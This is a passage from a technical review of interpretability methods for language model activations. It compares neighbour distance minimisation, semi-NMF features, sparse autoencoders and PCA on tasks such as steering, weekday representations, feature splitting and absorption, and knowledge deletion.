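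A small artificial network trained to store 40 features in 12 dimensions behaved this way. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one from each group active at a time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, while those from different groups were orthogonal. Stein and colleagues had found a similar pattern with colours and shapes in CLIP.

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, uses only recorded activations. It multiplies them by a rotation matrix R and cuts the resulting coordinates into blocks. For each activation n and each block s, it finds the nearest other activation in that block, n*, and adjusts R to minimise

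(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾)

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation in block s. Suppose the text contains seven days and a hundred topics in every combination. If one block holds the day and another the topic, the activations gather at 7 points in the first and 100 in the second, so most have a very close neighbour. If each block holds some of both, up to 700 points are spread over each block and the neighbours are further away. Minimising the distances therefore separates the two.

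The method begins with small blocks of equal size. During training, it measures how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merges the pair if that amount stays too high. It stops merging when no such pair remains.

Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on the Mary and John task and the year-completion task, whose mechanisms in GPT-2 Small earlier researchers had worked out. They chose five pieces of information that the model uses, such as the previous token or the last two digits of the starting year. For each, they replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt where that information was different, and measured the effect on the output. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

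| Way of dividing the space | Effect of each block | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| PCA, better of two arrangements | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

These are averages over the five tests. PCA does better than a random rotation but spreads most of the information over several blocks. PCA and the neighbour-distance method both use orthogonal blocks of the same sizes, so the difference in their results can come from how they choose directions but not from orthogonality or block size.

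The advantage over SAEs is less clear. Without a correction for block size or variance, the clusters of SAE features concentrate the information almost as well. Huang and Hahn also used these same tests to choose the settings for their method. They adapted their clustering from work that grouped SAE features by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues found this similarity to be a poor guide to which features belong together, so a better grouping might narrow the gap further.

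To interpret the blocks, Huang and Hahn looked for tokens with similar values in one block. For a single occurrence of "a" at layer 4 of GPT-2, one block matched it with other occurrences of "a", another with words that also followed "under", a third with tokens at a similar position in the text, and a fourth with passages about licences and permission. The blocks generally had the same roles for other tokens. Each block behaves like a variable, such as "previous word", that can take many values.

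They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, on prompts that contradict what a model has learned. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks for the field of the prize. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen, one block of 256 dimensions affected only the recalled answer, and another block of 64 dimensions affected only the copied one. In the baseline divisions, the blocks that affected one answer typically affected the other too. Nobody has mapped these mechanisms in detail, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on GPT-2.

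These blocks do not isolate Monday. Huang and Hahn started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and they acknowledge that the division is not fine enough for variables with only a few values, such as whether a passage is positive or negative. A ring of weekdays needs only two dimensions, so it would probably share a block with many other features. In the block for the current word, "Monday" is one of thousands of values, and finding it still requires searching for directions inside the block.

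## Steering with semi-NMF features and merging them into broader ones

In a study first posted in June 2025, Shafran and colleagues used semi-NMF features to steer language models. With semi-NMF, they also found a separate feature for each day of the week, whereas Huang and Hahn's blocks are too large to isolate Monday. The weekday features came from sentences about time, so it is unclear how much of their detail is due to the method and how much to the text and the number of features.

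### Features made of neuron groups

The study decomposes the neuron activations of one MLP layer as

A ≈ ZY

Here A holds the activations, with one column per token, whereas in the earlier formulas it stood for the amounts. Each column of Z is a feature, and Y holds the amounts, which cannot be negative. During fitting, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1% of each feature's entries in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and the largest 5% in GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers. A feature is therefore a group of about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, or about 154 of the 3,072 in a GPT-2 Small layer.

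If vᵢ is the vector that neuron i writes to the residual stream, the direction of a feature z there is

f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Most terms are zero. A negative entry means the feature is associated with a lower value of the corresponding neuron, which matters for the weekdays.

The main experiments used only 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues took 20 concepts from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations.

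Random starts, cluster centres and singular vectors all led to similar average scores, though random starts took more than twice as many steps as cluster centres. Runs with similar averages may still have found different features. *DUNE*, a study of vision models (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), lists semi-NMF as effective at separating concepts but unstable across repeated runs.

### Detecting the concepts

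To test whether a feature responds to its concept, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five sentences that fit the feature's label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activation. The score is

log (average over the fitting sentences / average over the neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score above zero means the feature responds more to its own concept.

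They ran the test with k = 100, 200, 300 and 400 features. Across the layers and models, over 75% of the features had positive scores. The scores were about as good as those of large public SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers, and better than those of small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. The features' scores varied a lot with depth. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6.

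The fitting sentences are new, so a feature that responds only to one of the 200 original sentences should do badly. But like the test that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons, this one can't detect overly broad features, because the instructions specify a completely unrelated topic for the neutral sentences.

Increasing k raised the scores in most layers but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma, where Shafran and colleagues suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts. Neither result shows directly whether the features became narrower, because the neutral sentences were equally unrelated at every k.

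### Steering against SAEs and difference-in-means

In the steering test, the researchers amplified one feature at a time while the models continued the prompt "I think that". Using the same multiple for every feature would favour those with longer vectors, so they amplified each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had moved a chosen distance from their usual values, measured by KL divergence. They used seven distances, tried each feature and its negative, and generated eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 per feature.

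GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations as in AxBench, but only for the concept and fluency. Each feature's score comes from its best setting. The same ratings were also used to pick that setting, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. AxBench avoided this problem by testing on separate instructions.

With k = 100, semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which had the advantage of 72 sentences written to express each concept and 72 neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the average over a concept's sentences also picks up unrelated things the sentences share, especially in early layers, where the activations contain less context.

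The scores are still low, given a maximum of 2. Semi-NMF's average in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and reached 0.45 in layer 23. Letting each feature use more neurons generally made steering worse. In layer 23, the average fell to 0.41 with 5% of the neurons and 0.34 with 10%. These differences are small compared with the variation between features.

There are several reasons to doubt that semi-NMF is better than SAEs in general:

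- **The concepts differ.** Each unsupervised method steers towards whatever its own features represent. The semi-NMF features come from text about 20 chosen concepts, whereas the public SAE features are a random sample of 100 from a large dictionary.
- **Many SAE features don't steer.** Shafran and colleagues did not filter out features with little effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues did.
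- **The small SAEs are weak opponents.** They have only 100 features, and the team trained 252 of them to find usable ones. With a weak sparsity penalty, too many features were active at once, and with a strong one, many were never active.

For the later layers, the team also labelled features using the tokens that each feature's direction promotes. A steering test on such a feature therefore partly checks whether the model writes the words that the feature's label was based on.

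Shafran and colleagues left PCA and ICA out of the comparison because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs at influencing models. The evidence against PCA comes partly from AxBench, which tested only one component per concept, and *ICA Lens* has since challenged the poor results for ICA. Because the study omits both methods, it can't show whether semi-NMF steers better than PCA, or whether any advantage comes from its non-negative amounts. It also omits single neurons, the natural baseline for an MLP layer. In a survey, Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and note that large-scale comparisons are still limited.

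### From Monday to "day of the week"

Shafran and colleagues then asked what happens to detailed features when there is room for fewer of them. They factored the activations with k = 400, then factored the resulting features with k = 200, and continued with 100 and 50. The first two steps are

A ≈ Z₀Y₀

Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁

so the activations are approximately Z₁Y₁Y₀. The columns of Z₁ are broader features, and Y₁ records how much of each one goes into every narrow feature. After the last step, they adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the overall error.

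One experiment merged semi-NMF features in GPT-2 Small, using 200 sentences about units of time. Features for single weekdays merged into features for parts of the week, such as the weekend or the middle of the week, and these merged into a "day of week" feature. The weekend feature was active on "Saturday", "Sunday" and the word "weekend".

A small calculation shows why merging favours what the days share. Suppose that each day's feature has length one and consists of a shared part and an exclusive part, each with half of the squared length, and that all these parts are at right angles. Any two days then have a cosine of 0.5. The average of several days keeps the shared part in full but dilutes the exclusive parts:

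| Features averaged | Squared length from the shared part |
|---|---|
| One day | 50% |
| Two days | 67% |
| Seven days | 87.5% |

A smaller k produces broader features from the same activations. Some merging is inevitable when 400 features are reduced to 200, so which features merge is more informative than the merging itself. The weekdays merged in a sensible order. Shafran and colleagues show similar trees for subjects such as dining and music, but they selected these by hand from a larger set.

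The names in these trees come from the texts that activate each feature most, and people find patterns in such texts fairly easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on BERT in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They saw one in 80% of the sets that most activated a single coordinate, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is special, and the weekday tree needs evidence from an intervention.

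### Amplifying shared and exclusive neurons

The features for the days of the week share many of their strongest neurons. Saturday and Sunday share additional neurons, as do the five working days, and each day also has some of its own. These features overlap little with randomly chosen other features.

Shafran and colleagues tested these groups in GPT-2 Large. Again using the prompt "I think that", they amplified either the neurons shared by all seven days or the neurons exclusive to one day, and measured how much each day's logit changed. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by x relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by eˣ.

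| Neurons amplified | Change for the day itself | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven logits, by between 4.7 and 6.0. These neurons strongly promote weekdays but hardly distinguish between them.

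The exclusive neurons do distinguish between the days. Each day's neurons raised that day's logit more than any other day's, and they lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions were between neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday's logit and Saturday's slightly raising Sunday's. The change in a day's own logit exceeded the next-highest change by 1.7 to 5.2, which multiplies the ratio of the two days' probabilities by about 5 to 180. Tuesday's neurons mostly lowered the other days' logits and raised Tuesday's by only 0.5.

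This is good evidence that the MLP layer contains detail at the level of single days, and that semi-NMF can help find it. But the researchers obtained the exclusive neurons by comparing the seven features and removing the neurons they shared. The Monday feature contains both the exclusive and the shared neurons. If the two effects simply added up, amplifying the whole feature would raise Monday by 7.8 and the other days by 4.3 to 5.2. It would favour Monday over the other days, but much of its effect would be to make the model more likely to name any day.

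The published changes cover only the seven days of the week. They don't include "January", "hour" or an unrelated noun, so readers can't tell whether the shared neurons represent days of the week or something broader, such as units of time.

The team also looked for hierarchies beyond the weekdays, using 873 sentences about parts and members of everyday things, such as the tires of a car. They factored the activations with k = 500 and then k = 200, and linked each broad parent feature to its narrower children. In Llama, an average of 46% of the tokens most promoted by a parent's children were also among the 50 tokens the parent promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different tokens from one another.

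Shafran and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as strong evidence that the hierarchies belong to the model and are not artefacts of the decomposition. The second factorisation fits the parents to the children, so the two should share some effects even if the model has no such hierarchies. Even an average of unrelated features would probably promote some of the tokens that each of them promotes. Comparing real parents with such arbitrary averages would be a better control. The parents also miss more than half of their children's tokens.

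*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that statistics about which words appear together can produce the same hierarchical arrangement, in which each vector has a parent part and a child-specific part. It finds the predicted arrangement in the output vocabulary vectors of Gemma 2B. A model could therefore have a "day" part in every weekday feature without any special mechanism for hierarchies. The intervention still shows what the neurons do, regardless of how the hierarchy arose.

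### Splitting and absorption in SAEs

Merging is the reverse of feature splitting, where an SAE with a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as in the "bank" example. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a larger SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general category. So how fine an SAE's features are also depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

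Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting may reflect how models build specific concepts out of shared neurons, and need not be a by-product of SAE training. The weekday experiment supports this for weekdays. But shared neurons can't be the whole explanation, because SAE training can also favor splitting when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with only two round clusters in 100 dimensions, where a dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. They also report that a simple two-valued property in GPT-2 Small, the position of a name, was spread over at least ten SAE features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Interventions like the one on weekdays could show whether such fragments do different things, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had shown this for the position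 features.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a method similar to the repeated semi-NMF. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE had 2,304 features and explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four features for each. Features of a large SAE are therefore often combinations of more basic ones. The researchers also found that larger SAEs split the features of smaller ones and also add some features with information the smaller ones miss. They advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

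Absorption is a less obvious problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates on them instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own feature. Someone who read only the general feature's top examples would not notice the omission.

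The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose that a general concept has direction w₁ and a specific one has direction w₂, at right angles and both of length one, and that the specific concept occurs only together with the general one. There are two ways to represent a token that has both:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | w₁ + w₂ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (w₁ + w₂)/√2 alone | w₁ + w₂ | 1.41 |

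Both are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so the SAE builds the general concept into the specific feature and switches the general feature off. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower features stands for "none of the others".

The best-known case of absorption concerns spelling in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature detects words that start with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. Shi and colleagues report that when researchers removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Absorption occurred in up to about 35% of cases in the SAEs tested, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These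 rates come only from spelling tasks and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

The weekday features have a similar structure, since each one contains the neurons for days in general as well as those for its own day. The cause must be different, because Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons in a feature and put no penalty on the amounts. Their version of semi-NMF lacks the incentive in the table, but it doesn't favour a separate "day" feature either, so they had to factor the features again to get one.

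SAEs can also be too coarse. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few features merges correlated concepts, because reconstructing several of them roughly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one exactly. Semi-NMF with a small k should merge close relatives for the same reason. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when an SAE will represent a family such as apples, bananas and pears by a shared "fruit" direction alone. If m members of the family are active and α measures how large their individual parts are, this becomes the cheaper solution once the sparsity penalty exceeds

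α²m/(m − 1)

Halving the members' individual parts therefore cuts the threshold to a quarter.

### How far k and the text set the detail

The repeated factorisation shows that k has a large effect, since the same activations gave single days or "day of week" depending on the number of features. But a larger k doesn't guarantee narrower features, and the model evidently matters too. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and other colleagues used 100 million activations from general text to divide activation space into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's clearly shifted from broad themes to narrow patterns, such as one word in varying contexts, while most of Llama's were still broad even with 32,000. Having more regions also didn't consistently improve steering.

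The text also affects how fine the features are, because a rare concept adds little to the reconstruction error. The prompt used to generate the sentences about time specified more than ten examples of every day and month, which would make at least 190 mentions in 200 sentences, far more than in ordinary text. With 400 features for 200 sentences on one subject, there were plenty for each day to have its own, much as there were for kinds of dog in the captions about dogs.

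*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tried to delete knowledge from a model using features found in text that lacked close neighbours of the target concept. It used semi-NMF to find features for 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from 300 sentences about each concept and 300 general sentences from Wikipedia. It then removed those features from the MLP weights and tested the model with four-option multiple-choice questions.

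| Method, on Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy on the deleted concept | Accuracy on similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF features | 43.7% | 69.9% |
| SAE features (CRISP) | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Edit to the token embeddings only | 49.4% | 86.4% |

Removing the semi-NMF features caused only slightly more forgetting than editing the embeddings, but did much more damage to related topics such as other fantasy novels. One likely reason is that factorising general Wikipedia sentences does little to separate Harry Potter from the rest of fantasy. The strength of the edit may also have contributed. The SAE-based method did similar damage, so the problem isn't specific to semi-NMF.

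No experiment has varied k and the text separately, so we don't know how much each contributed to the weekday result. The detection and steering tests don't help answer this because they never compare a concept with its close neighbours. Language models also write the labels and test sentences and judge the output. Shafran and colleagues checked the judge against people on 50 examples and found good agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but this doesn't make up for the missing comparison between close neighbours.

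The benchmarks also stop at 400 features, and the team leaves larger numbers to future work. If general text covered a hundred subjects as varied as time, the same detail would take about 40,000 features. Larger dictionaries are harder to learn correctly, even for SAEs. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond SAEs* that the average cosine between a standard SAE's directions and the true ones, in artificial data with 768 dimensions, fell from 0.98 with 3,072 true directions to 0.37 with 12,288.

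At that scale, semi-NMF would also have enough features to reconstruct everything, and the squared error couldn't distinguish between sets of features that all fit perfectly. Limiting the neurons per feature wouldn't help, because two features per neuron, one for each sign, would satisfy the limit and still fit perfectly. A penalty on the amounts of each feature used could help, but it also favors absorption.
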